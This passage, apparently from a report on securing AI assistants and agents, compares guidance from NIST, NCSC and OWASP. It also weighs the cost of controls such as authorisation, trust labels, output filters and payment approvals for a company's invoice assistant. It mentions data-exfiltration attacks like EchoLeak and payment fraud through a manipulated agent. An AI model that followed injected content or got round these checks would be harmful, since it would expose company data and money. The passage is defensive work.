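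NIST offers less for these systems so far. It is writing control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of security controls adapted to a particular use. In the October 2026 version of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the overlays for language model assistants and agents are still proposals. The only outline available is for predictive AI, which doesn't include assistants or agents.

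In August 2026, the NCSC published interim guidance on agents, which formal guidance will replace. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) explains that the guidance starts with how much autonomy an agent needs, from suggesting actions to taking them alone. The NCSC then calls for sandboxing, a separate identity for each agent, human oversight and a way to shut the agent down, and tells developers not to rely on the model's own safety features.

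In May, the NCSC and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on adopting agents. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* describes its scope as threats to agents and weaknesses within them, including those from components and integrations.

| Guidance | Stages it covers most directly | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 embeddings entry | Admission, vector store, search, retrieval logs | Voluntary, replaced in August 2026 |
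| OWASP, 2026 list (as described by SC Media) | Vector store, prompt contents, supply chain, tool permissions | Voluntary |
| OWASP, list for agents (as described by Giskard) | Stored memory, tool supply chain, calls, messages between agents | Voluntary |
| NIST, overlays for assistants and agents | None yet | Proposed |
| NCSC, 2025 post by David C | Prompt labels, calls, logs | Advice |
| NCSC, August 2026 guidance (as described by Heaton) | Permissions, sandboxing, oversight, shutdown | Interim advice |
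| Joint guidance (as described by NCSC-NZ) | Agent components, integrations and later use | Advice |

None of these documents is a law, but they may still matter after a breach, when a customer or regulator asks what precautions the company took. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to grow and advises companies to keep records of how they reduced their risks (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026).

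### Whether full coverage costs too much

Published figures partly support developers who say that all these controls are too expensive, but some controls add little delay. Authorisation added about 19 milliseconds per search in Arceo and Narsing's test, and by Microsoft's estimate, scanning the clerk's request at every point adds less than a second. Controlling how data flows through an agent can add more overhead. CaMeL's task completion rate was seven percentage points lower than an undefended agent's, and it used nearly three times as many tokens. If the pump company spends £1,000 a month on model fees, a similar increase in tokens would raise the bill to about £2,800.

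An output filter can also delay an answer by more than its scan time. Applications usually show an answer word by word as the model writes it, but FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, a guide for financial companies, points out that an output filter needs the whole answer first. If an answer takes 12 seconds to write, the clerk sees a blank screen for all 12, even if the filter takes only a tenth of a second. The application could show the text immediately and withdraw it if the filter rejects it, but the clerk may already have read it.

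The objection is convincing against putting every control on every application, but much weaker against the controls that matter most for payments. Ordinary software can compare an account number with a supplier record almost instantly. Phoning to confirm a new account costs more because it takes a person's time. If the pump company makes 20 such calls a month at £4 each, it spends £80 a month, which it recovers if the calls prevent one £4,180 fraud every 52 months.

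A company can save more by matching the controls to what the assistant can do. The read-only assistants in the table below answer questions from a fixed collection and have no outside tools or saved memory.

| Control | Read-only, public documents | Read-only, internal documents | Makes payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and provenance | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Vector store protection | Against changes only | Against changes and theft | Against changes and theft |
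| Authorisation at search | Can omit | Needed | Needed |
| Trust labels | Tags in the prompt | Tags in the prompt | Labels that software tracks |
| Tool vetting | Can omit | Can omit | Needed |
| Checks on calls | Can omit | Can omit | Needed, with approval for new accounts |
| Outbound limits | Block automatic images and links | Block automatic images and links | Needed for every tool as well |
| Logging | Basic | Passages and users | Passages, users, calls and approvals |
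| Removal | Needed | Needed | Needed, with a plan to reverse payments |

A read-only assistant still needs limits on images and links because of attacks like EchoLeak. Admission control and removal also matter, because the assistant's answers can cause harm if a clerk acts on them.

The joint guidance similarly recommends deploying gradually, starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. David C goes further and argues that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The pump company could remove the payment tool and keep most of the benefit. The assistant would draft each payment, and the clerk would approve it in the bank's software. This might take a minute per invoice, and the clerk would still have to check the account number.
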